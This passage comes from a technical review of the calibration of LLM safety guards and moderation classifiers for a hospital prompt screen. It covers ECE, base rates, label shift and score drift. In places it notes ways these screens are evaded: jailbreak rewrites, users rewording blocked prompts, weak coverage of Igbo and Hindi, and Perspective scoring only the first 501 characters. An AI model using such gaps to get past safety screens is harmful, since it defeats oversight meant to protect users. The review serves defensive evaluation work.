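| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0 to 68.1 | 19.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2 to 34.7 | 20.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6 to 33.4 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 8.0 to 50.5 | 19.7 | 40.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 8.2 to 59.4 | 15.5 | 54.4 |
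| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4 to 33.8 | 18.1 | 34.9 |

The evidence that all six guards are poorly calibrated on prompts is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them. WildGuard has the lowest ECE and the original Llama Guard the highest when ECE is averaged over seven benchmarks, which is the usual summary. Much of this difference comes from two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, SimpleSafetyTests with 100 and HarmBench with 239. A guard that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on both. Each also has the same weight in the average as ToxicChat, which has 2,853 prompts from real users. Without the two harmful-only benchmarks, the guards' averages are much closer together, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive ranks above WildGuard.

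The same guard can also be well calibrated on one benchmark and badly calibrated on another. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. A hospital can't infer its guard's ECE from a published average unless its own prompts resemble the test prompts.

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that guards tend to be overconfident, but the reliability diagrams don't show this for every guard. The paper's appendix lists six of the nine as overconfident. The other three are the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge, which classifies only responses. Llama Guard 2 and Aegis-Guard-Defensive have almost the same average ECE on prompts, yet only Llama Guard 2 is listed as overconfident.

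Jailbreaks made calibration much worse for half of the guards. Liu and colleagues tested the guards on plain HarmBench prompts and on versions that attack methods had rewritten to get past a model's safety training. ECE was higher on the rewritten prompts for Llama Guard 3 (46.2%, up from 8.8%), Llama Guard 2 (59.6%, up from 30.3%) and WildGuard (34.9%, up from 6.3%). It barely changed for the original Llama Guard and fell somewhat for the two Aegis guards, but all three had already done badly on the plain prompts. Guards did better when they judged the responses to these attacks, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

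WildGuard's result is the most striking, because it combined that ECE of 34.9% with an F1 score of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues take this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still report unreliable confidence. Overconfidence cannot be the main reason for the high ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Overconfidence can therefore explain at most about 13 points of the ECE, and at least 21 points would have to come from underconfidence.

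That would be odd for a guard that is usually more than 90% confident. Perhaps jailbreaks made WildGuard less confident in verdicts that were nearly all correct, or perhaps the F1 and the ECE use different labels or settings. Either way, these numbers are weak evidence that jailbreaks make WildGuard overconfident. The evidence is much stronger for the original Llama Guard, which has an ECE of 69.3%. A guard's confidence in its own verdict never falls below 50%, so underconfidence can't exceed 50 points, and an ECE that high must include many confident errors.

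Calibration on responses also varied with the chatbot that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's answers to 37.3% on Koala's. Each group contains only about 60 responses, so some of the difference is probably noise.

### Safety-Flag: the same items for guards and general models

Companies also screen text with general-purpose language models, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared these with guard models on the same items. Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, so that a model couldn't do well by flagging everything. Some items are prompts, and others are exchanges with a chatbot, descriptions of actions or statements about social groups.

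Six open general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, output either (A) to flag the item or (B) not to flag it. They also output a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Hu computed a second confidence from the softmax over the two option letters, the method the previous section described for "safe" and "unsafe". The results below are in percent.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
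|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 | 36.8 | 18.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, so it would block most of what the hospital's nurses ask. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items, yet its ECE was nearly the lowest of the six models on token probabilities and the lowest by a wide margin on stated confidence. An operator who chose a screen by ECE on stated confidence would therefore choose OLMo despite its high miss rate.

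OLMo was right on 68% of all items, and if its miscalibration was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 80%. It made many mistakes but was less confident than most of the other models, which lowered its ECE. ECE also doesn't distinguish a missed threat from a false alarm.

Pooling the benchmarks also lowers OLMo's ECE. Hu computed each ECE from all seven benchmarks together to reduce small-sample bias. On single benchmarks, OLMo's ECE ranged from 3.9% on Aegis to 44.6% on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of harmful items. Its seven separate figures average 17.2%, about the same as Gemma-2-9B's. Pooling can hide errors because overconfidence on one benchmark offsets underconfidence on another in the same bin. Small samples are unlikely to explain the difference between OLMo's average and its pooled figure, since the other five models' averages are within half a point of their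 pooled figures.

Hu's choice of bins mattered much less. When each bin held the same number of verdicts, the ECEs changed by at most 0.3 points. Hu also estimated how much the results might vary with a different sample of items. The 95% intervals were 10.5% to 15.3% for OLMo and 34.3% to 39.5% for Llama, so chance can't explain the gap between them.

Hu found that all six models were overconfident, with average confidence of 94% and average accuracy of 74%. This 20-point gap almost equals their average ECE of 19.7%, so there was very little underconfidence to offset it. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in general models that classify images and text without special training. With a typical wording of the instruction, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 points in all 14 cases. The share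 of errors with confidence above 0.9 ranged from 8% to 94.5%, so similar average gaps can accompany very different numbers of confident mistakes.

### How much depends on the wording of the question

Some of the behaviour that Hu measured depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model. Hu repeated the test for four models on three benchmarks with the answer letters swapped, so that (A) meant "do not flag". Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. OLMo's miss rate on a benchmark of moral judgements fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction without changing the letters had less effect, though it still cut Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest to 49%.

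Hu concludes that Gemma and OLMo are biased towards one answer position, because their errors changed direction in four cases. Llama still flagged too much in all three benchmarks, so Hu doesn't count its change as a reversal. But its fall from 97% to 33% is large, and the headline figure of 85% is probably due in large part to Llama's bias towards the letter A. These results are good evidence that a general model can screen very badly with a given prompt, but much weaker evidence about how the same model would behave with another prompt. Hu didn't report how the swap affected calibration.

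### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six general models. For Qwen2.5-7B, using stated confidence reduced ECE from 19.5% to 8.6%. This is somewhat surprising, since no formula ties stated confidence to the probability of the verdict. It may be because the softmax gives values close to 1 for most verdicts, whereas a written score such as "8 out of 10" is further from certainty, even if the model gives that score routinely.

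For every model, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at ranking errors below correct verdicts. Hu sorted each model's verdicts from most to least confident, computed the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on, and averaged the results. A lower average means that the errors sit nearer the bottom of the list. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-7B (0.096 for token probabilities against 0.102 for stated confidence) and larger for OLMo (0.246 against 0.305). Ties on the ten-point scale probably explain part of the gap.

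The better signal therefore depends on its use. In this test, stated confidence was less misleading for a moderator who reads the number as the chance that a verdict is right, while token probabilities were better for software that picks verdicts for human review. Hu found that a simple correction could also make token probabilities much better calibrated without changing their order.

### Whether guards are better calibrated than general models

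Hu tested four guards on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the one on moral judgements because content-safety guards aren't built for it. The figures are again percentages.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Average of six general models | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 |

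WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks named after them. Hu therefore also averaged the guards' ECE over only the guard-benchmark pairs with no documented overlap, and got 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general models. All four guards also raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average. But ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, at least partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

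The guards' advantage in calibration is smaller than it looks from the averages, because Llama-3.1-8B alone raises the general models' average ECE considerably. The other five average about 17% on the same six benchmarks, slightly below ShieldGemma's ECE. Qwen2.5-32B averages about 14%, better than two of the four guards, although it is several times larger than any of them. Training a model as a guard probably does help calibration, but we can't tell by how much from comparing four guards with six general models of different sizes.

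### Splitting ECE by the true label

Some researchers compute ECE separately for harmful and harmless items to look for failures that the pooled figure hides. In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo has 31% and 6%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, makes this measure central to its argument. On one set of indirect attacks, Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled ECE of 6.2%, which would normally count as good calibration, but its ECE on the true attacks alone was 90.7%.

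It's natural to conclude that the pooled figure concealed terrible calibration. However, even a perfectly calibrated guard can show a large gap of this kind. Suppose such a guard gives 1,000 prompts one of two risk scores, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Risk score | Verdict | Confidence | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Safe | 0.98 | 18 | 882 |
| 0.70 | Unsafe | 0.70 | 70 | 30 |

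Of the 900 "safe" verdicts, 98% are right, and of the 100 "unsafe" verdicts, 70% are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both rows, so the ECE is zero. The ECE is much higher on the 88 harmful prompts alone. The guard passed 18 of them with confidence 0.98 and was always wrong, a gap of 0.98. It flagged the other 70 with confidence 0.70 and was always right, a gap of 0.30. The ECE on harmful prompts is therefore (18 × 0.98 + 70 × 0.30) / 88, or 44%. The same calculation gives 4% on harmless prompts.

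A well-calibrated guard can appear miscalibrated when harmful and harmless prompts are assessed separately, because the split uses the true labels, which the guard didn't have when it set its confidence. Calibration requires that 2% of prompts with a score of 0.02 be harmful, and a researcher who looks only at those 2% will find that the guard was confidently wrong about every one. When harmful prompts are rare, as they usually are, the measured calibration error tends to be much higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

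An ECE of 90.7% on attacks still reflects badly on Prompt Guard 2, since it means the detector missed most of them and gave them very low risk scores. But this is a failure of detection, which the miss rate would show more plainly. The pooled ECE of 6.2% can also be accurate if attacks made up only a small part of the test set, as the two figures together suggest. Likewise, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE of 73% on harmless items mostly restates its false-alarm rate of 85%. Llama is miscalibrated, but the evidence for that is its pooled ECE of 36.8%. Benchmarks with only one kind of prompt have the same flaw, which is why the harmful-only sets distort Liu and colleagues' averages.

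*From Detection to Decision* (2026), another study of prompt-injection detectors, handles the problem more cleanly because it doesn't present confident misses as a fault in calibration. Besides ECE and the miss rate, it reports the average attack probability that a detector gave to the attacks it missed. A low average means the detector was confident when it missed attacks, so a rule that sends uncertain prompts to a human wouldn't catch them.

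### Newer guards

Both main studies tested small or older models. Liu and colleagues' guards date from 2023 and 2024, and Hu's largest general model with a full set of results has 32 billion parameters. Hu included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as a reference, but could report only its verdicts and stated confidence because its interface doesn't return token probabilities. For the same reason, *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the ECE column blank for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Outside researchers can't measure token-based calibration for models like these.

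In 2026, *Safety Reconstructed* compared two newer open guards, Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with older guards and with its own LLaDA-Guard, which scores a prompt by testing whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" better predicts the prompt's words. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks of prompts and responses. Lower is better in every column.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
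|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |

The newer commercial guards are no better calibrated than the older ones, and Llama Guard 4 is worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures. Its log loss is especially poor. Log loss is the average of the training penalty from the previous section, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. A guard that always answered 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69, and Llama Guard 4's is higher. Its Brier score is better than that guard's (0.127 against 0.25), which confirms that it wasn't wrong more often than a coin toss. But the log loss penalty has no upper limit, and Llama Guard 4 must have made some of its errors with extreme confidence.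 A harmless prompt with a risk score of 0.999 receives a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for a score of 0.5. A buyer who compared only ECE would miss this problem, because Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard.

These figures aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues', even for the same guard on the same benchmark. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 14.5%, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 7.7%. For WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the figures are 33.8% and 20.6%. The gap is wider for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on that benchmark, with 28.8% in *Safety Reconstructed* and 4.5% in the study by Pham and colleagues, probably because *Safety Reconstructed* ran it in "strict" mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe. The F1 scores also differ, at 66% and 79%, so the two studies were in effect testing different classifiers, and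 an ECE means little unless the guard's settings are reported with it.

Pham and colleagues also tested the small Qwen3Guard on inputs unlike those it was built for. Its ECE was between 4.5% and 7.5% on four standard sets of prompts, but 49% on logs of AI agents' actions, and 40% and 41% on two tests that required it to apply a policy supplied with the input. Llama Guard 3 had ECEs of 32% to 41% on the same three tests. Qwen3Guard's F1 on the agent logs was below 10%, so it missed nearly all the unsafe ones while still giving its verdicts fairly high confidence.

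Training can improve calibration. Pham and colleagues retrained the small Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, and added a penalty for overconfidence. Its ECE fell below 10% on all three tests. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be robust to changes in wording and reports that this cut ECE by 35% to 40% for Llama Guard models, but Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of 23% to 25% on BeaverTails.

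There is much less evidence on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *ProbGuard* reports ECEs of 10% to 36% for it and 14% to 27% for Qwen3Guard. But the guards were given only the first ten tokens of a chatbot's response, and the study compared their scores with the share of possible continuations that would be unsafe. A guard could do badly at this forecast and still be well calibrated on complete prompts, so these figures don't show how well calibrated either guard would be as the hospital's prompt screen.

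Reasoning guards in general may have a more basic problem than a high ECE. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text, one that reasons before its verdict and one that gives only a label. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When almost every verdict comes with full confidence, ECE is essentially the error rate, and the score adds almost nothing to the verdict. If the same is true of reasoning guards for text, an operator would see the same score of 1.00 for the nurse's blocked question and a plainly dangerous one.

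## Why a calibrated score can be wrong in deployment

Suppose the hospital finds a guard with an ECE of zero on a large benchmark. Its scores could still be far too high on the hospital's own traffic, even if the model is unchanged, because calibration depends on both the guard and the population of prompts.

### Harm is rarer in use than in tests

Harmful prompts make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of ordinary traffic because researchers usually collect them separately. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, researchers have to label about 100,000 prompts from ordinary traffic to find 100 harmful ones. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts, 504 of them adversarial, and tested them on three new sets that were each exactly half adversarial.

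A balanced test makes a guard's flags look much more reliable than they will be in use. The table shows a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on 100,000 prompts:

| | Balanced test | One harmful prompt in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 50,000 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Correct flags | 45,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98.9% | 8.3% |

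The guard's error rates are the same in both columns, but the second column has so many harmless prompts that 1% of them outnumber all the harmful ones ten to one.

A lower false-alarm rate helps, but most flags can still be wrong when harmful prompts are rare. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, an earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen chatbot traffic, wrongly flagged about one legitimate query in 260, or 0.38%. If that version had 90% recall, 19% of its flags would be correct if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

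Figures this low occur in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes automated checks on the output of MagicSchool's AI tools for schools. Before a redesign, only 0.6% of the flags were right, and false alarms took analysts' attention away from real failures. The redesign raised the share to 49%. The same arithmetic applies to prompt screening, although these checks are run on responses.

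Some evaluations now report precision at more realistic prevalences. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), reports it at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. It also calculates precision from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, which matters when a test finds no false alarms. For example, zero false alarms among 100 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 3.7%. At 90% recall and 1% prevalence, a guard with that false-alarm rate would be wrong on 80% of its flags.

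Outsiders can seldom tell which prevalence is realistic. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that test prompts can be unrepresentative, and that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations for privacy reasons. The hospital can better estimate prevalence because it has its own logs.

### What a score of 0.9 means at another prevalence

Prevalence also changes the meaning of each individual score. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. It is simplest in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 0.9 becomes 9:

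new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in deployment / odds of harm in the calibration data)

Suppose a guard is calibrated on balanced data, where the odds that a prompt is harmful are 1. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, the odds there are 1/999. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 on the balanced data but 9/999 in deployment, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

This is much lower than the 8.3% in the first table because that figure covers all flagged prompts, many of which could score well above 0.9. On balanced data, a calibrated score of 0.9 is nine times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. The guard in the table flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag is 90 times as common among harmful prompts and is much stronger evidence of harm.

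The next table applies the formula to other scores and prevalences.

| Score, calibrated on balanced data | Chance of harm at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Small differences near the top of the scale matter when harm is rare. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 both mean near-certainty on balanced data, but at a prevalence of 0.1% the first means a 9% chance of harm and the second a 50% chance. A dashboard that rounds to two decimals shows the second as 1.00. If the nurse's 0.93 came from a guard calibrated on balanced data, it would mean about a 12% chance at the hospital's prevalence of 1%.

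*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains that even the best possible classifier for one population needs this correction in a population with a different prevalence.

To use the formula, the hospital needs to know what share of the prompts in the calibration data were harmful, which vendors may not publish. In Akinrele and Gowda's training set, the odds of harm were 504/190, or about 2.7. If one deployed prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a score of 0.9 calibrated on that set would correspond to a 0.3% probability of harm, about a third of the figure for balanced data.

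The formula also works only on scores that are calibrated to begin with. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that those of modern neural networks aren't, and measurements on guards suggest that most of theirs aren't either. The correction can magnify the error. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, shows that when prevalence changes, an error stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose a guard gives a score of 99% on balanced data when the correct score is 90%, an error of 9 percentage points. At a prevalence of 1%, the corrected score is 50% when it should be 8.3%, an error of about 42 points.

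### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts change, while the prompts within each class look as they did in the calibration data, a condition statisticians call label shift. In a simulation that met this assumption, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on balanced data and tested it on data with 10% of cases in one class and 90% in the other. The network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without the correction and 94.0% with it.

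Saerens and colleagues consider the assumption natural when researchers choose training cases only by their class, as in a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Researchers rarely build guard benchmarks this way. They may write harmless prompts to resemble harmful ones and take harmful prompts from collections of chatbot attacks. Neither group is a random sample of what the hospital's staff would type.

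The same threshold can produce different false-alarm rates on two collections of real, harmless prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flags 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the monitors flag 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. For the guard in the first table, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.6% would cut the share of its flags that are correct from 8.3% to 2.4%, even if prevalence stayed the same.

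*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes a condition that can rule out label shift using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A change in prevalence alone leaves AUC the same, so if AUC differs between the benchmark and the hospital's traffic, something else has changed and the formula doesn't apply. An unchanged AUC doesn't show that only prevalence has changed, because the prompts can change in other ways that happen to leave AUC the same.

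A change in prevalence probably doesn't explain Akinrele and Gowda's results. Their detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.98 on prompts from the same sources as its training data, but 0.87 on prompts from other public sources. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 96% of harmful prompts from the familiar sources and 58% from the others. The false-alarm rate is imprecise because each test set had only 40 harmless prompts, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Adjusting the scores for prevalence would not recover the missed detections.

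They found a similar problem in LLM Guard's injection detector, which they used without retraining. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts) was 0.72 on a standard set of injections. It was 0.45, slightly worse than random guessing, on a set whose harmless prompts contained wording typical of attacks. At a threshold that flagged 1% of those harmless prompts, the detector caught no attacks.

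### People who adapt to the screen

Akinrele and Gowda compared fixed sets of prompts. In deployment, someone who wants a harmful answer can reword a blocked prompt, so the screen changes what harmful prompts look like.

Suppose a guard is calibrated on a service's own traffic and gives 1,000 prompts a week one of two scores. Then 60 of the people behind the high-scoring harmful prompts find wording that gets the low score:

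| Risk score | Prompts before | Harmful before | Prompts after | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 (2%) | 960 | 78 (8%) |

Prevalence is 10.8% before and after, so the formula leaves the scores unchanged. But the low score now understates the risk by a factor of four, and the high score overstates it. Harmless users such as the nurse have less reason than harmful users to look for ways around the screen, so their share of the high-scoring prompts rises from 10% to 25%.

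With a fresh labelled sample, the operator could correct both scores until people adapted again. But recalibration can't separate the 78 harmful prompts from the 882 harmless ones with the same score. The higher ECEs that several guards showed on jailbreak prompts are consistent with this pattern. They may understate the problem, because those prompts came from a fixed benchmark. People who can test their wording against a particular screen could probably evade it more often.

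### Languages, dialects and long conversations

Pooling languages can hide miscalibration, as pooling benchmarks can. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tests guards on 669,280 prompts that ask for misinformation in many languages. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, while the rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. The guard may have passed many prompts in every language because its policy doesn't cover some of the misinformation, but that probably doesn't explain why it passed so many more in Igbo. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a prompt is harmless if the prompt is in Igbo than if it is in one of those other languages.

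*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. In one case it cites, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. One word is weak evidence about Hindi in general, but it shows how far apart two scores for the same content can be. The service also flags African-American English disproportionately, and *Toxic Bias* (2023) finds that it overestimates the toxicity of German text. A single threshold would therefore let through abuse in one language and block ordinary comments in another.

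Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of an input, so abuse later in a long text has no effect on the score. Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation omits this limit, and a user who sees a low score has no way to know that the rest of the text was not scored.

Evidence on whole conversations is more limited. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, ran ten moderation systems on conversations from real incidents. The commercial services, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, raised few false alarms but caught only 10% to 50% of the unsafe conversations. Length may not be the cause, because incidents probably over-represent conversations that existing safeguards had missed. The same services might do better on ordinary harmful conversations.

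### Which event the probability refers to

"This prompt is harmful" can mean that a person would label the prompt harmful, that it violates a written policy, or that a model would give a harmful answer. A score calibrated for one of these events can be badly miscalibrated for another.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares how often prompts are malicious with how often exchanges are harmful, using 6,000 prompts and seven models. It reports that 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 1,535 of the 41,944 exchanges (3.7%) were harmful, mostly because the models responded safely to malicious prompts. The average of a calibrated score must equal the frequency of the event it predicts, so a score calibrated for malicious prompts would on average be about 14 times too high for harmful exchanges. The chance of a harmful response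 also depends on the model. For 509 prompts, at least one of the seven models gave a harmful response, but all seven did so for only 18.

People label prompts differently even when they all agree to judge the prompt alone. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human labels with the original ones in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. The two sets of labels matched on 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A guard that reproduced the original labels with full confidence would have an ECE of zero against those labels and 27.5% against the new ones. The share of harmful prompts changed by only about 3 percentage points, so comparing the guard's average score with that share would hardly reveal the problem.

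Annotators disagreed more with the original labels when prompts were adversarial. They relabelled as harmful 18.7% of adversarial prompts originally labelled safe, compared with 7.0% of other prompts originally labelled safe. Some of a guard's apparent false alarms on adversarial tests may therefore be due to labelling errors.

Language models used in place of human annotators also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples. It argues that human annotators would probably disagree more.

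A single label also doesn't show how much people disagree about a borderline prompt. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the US rate each of 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Disagreement was greatest for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range. One prompt that divided people asked what the academic literature documents about self-harm, which is similar to the nurse's question.

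Li and colleagues then compared these ratings with scores from several models on 50 of the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, WildGuard's probability differed from the human ratings by 0.364 on average, barely better than random guessing at 0.386. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, differed by 0.263. This is good evidence against reading WildGuard's score as a measure of how harmful people find a prompt. It doesn't prove that WildGuard is miscalibrated for its own labels, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts and asked how harmful each one was. An average rating of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of people would call the prompt unsafe.

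The event that matters to the hospital is a prompt breaking its rules for clinical staff. If clinicians labelled the test prompts, they would almost certainly mark the nurse's question as harmless. Members of the public who didn't know who had asked it might disagree with each other.

### How Perspective API's scores changed

Scores can also lose their meaning when the vendor changes the model. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and at its peak the service processed 500 million requests a day. Newspapers used it to moderate comments, and AI researchers used it to measure how toxic their models' outputs were.

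Even within one version, users had trouble interpreting the scores. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say that the scores don't correspond to agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% probability of toxicity on that dataset, the same score would mean about 11% in a forum where 5% of comments are toxic. It was also unclear what counted as toxic. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label when only one of these two conditions was met.

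*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how retraining changed Perspective's scores. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A moderator who kept a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged about half as many of these prompts.

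The change also affected comparisons between language models. A common measure is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. In a summary of the study, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's result on toxic prompts was 0.75 with the original scores and 0.62 after the same outputs were rescored. A newer model that scored 0.70 in 2023 would have looked less toxic than GPT-3 if compared with the original result, but more toxic if compared with the rescored one.

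HELM, a benchmark that compared 37 language models, kept old toxicity scores while adding new models, so its rankings compared scores produced at different times. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs. One OpenAI model moved from 34th to 23rd place on the same measure, where first place is the least toxic.

The later scores weren't necessarily worse. Slurs and coded language change, so a toxicity model needs retraining from time to time. But Jigsaw didn't let users stay on an older version, and it said it couldn't announce every update. Rescoring shows that the scores changed, but researchers would need human labels to find out which version was closer to people's judgements.

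According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old text or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use as a fixed baseline for new systems.

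Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors aren't necessarily better. They see a similar risk in OpenAI's moderation service, where customers can call a model named "omni-moderation-latest" and OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. OpenAI's warning about recalibration covers this kind of upgrade.

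## Recalibrating scores and choosing thresholds

An operator can often correct a guard's scores without retraining it. The operator usually fits a formula that converts old scores into new ones, using prompts whose correct labels are known. This can bring the guard's confidence much closer to its accuracy, but any threshold chosen on the old scale must be converted too. The most common formula also cannot help an operator find the guard's mistakes.

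### Five ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number T before the softmax. In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for "safe" and 5 for "unsafe", a gap of 3 and a score of 0.953. With T = 3 the gap shrinks to 1:

e^(5/3) / (e^(2/3) + e^(5/3)) = 0.731

Every score moves towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on labelled prompts that were not used to train the guard.

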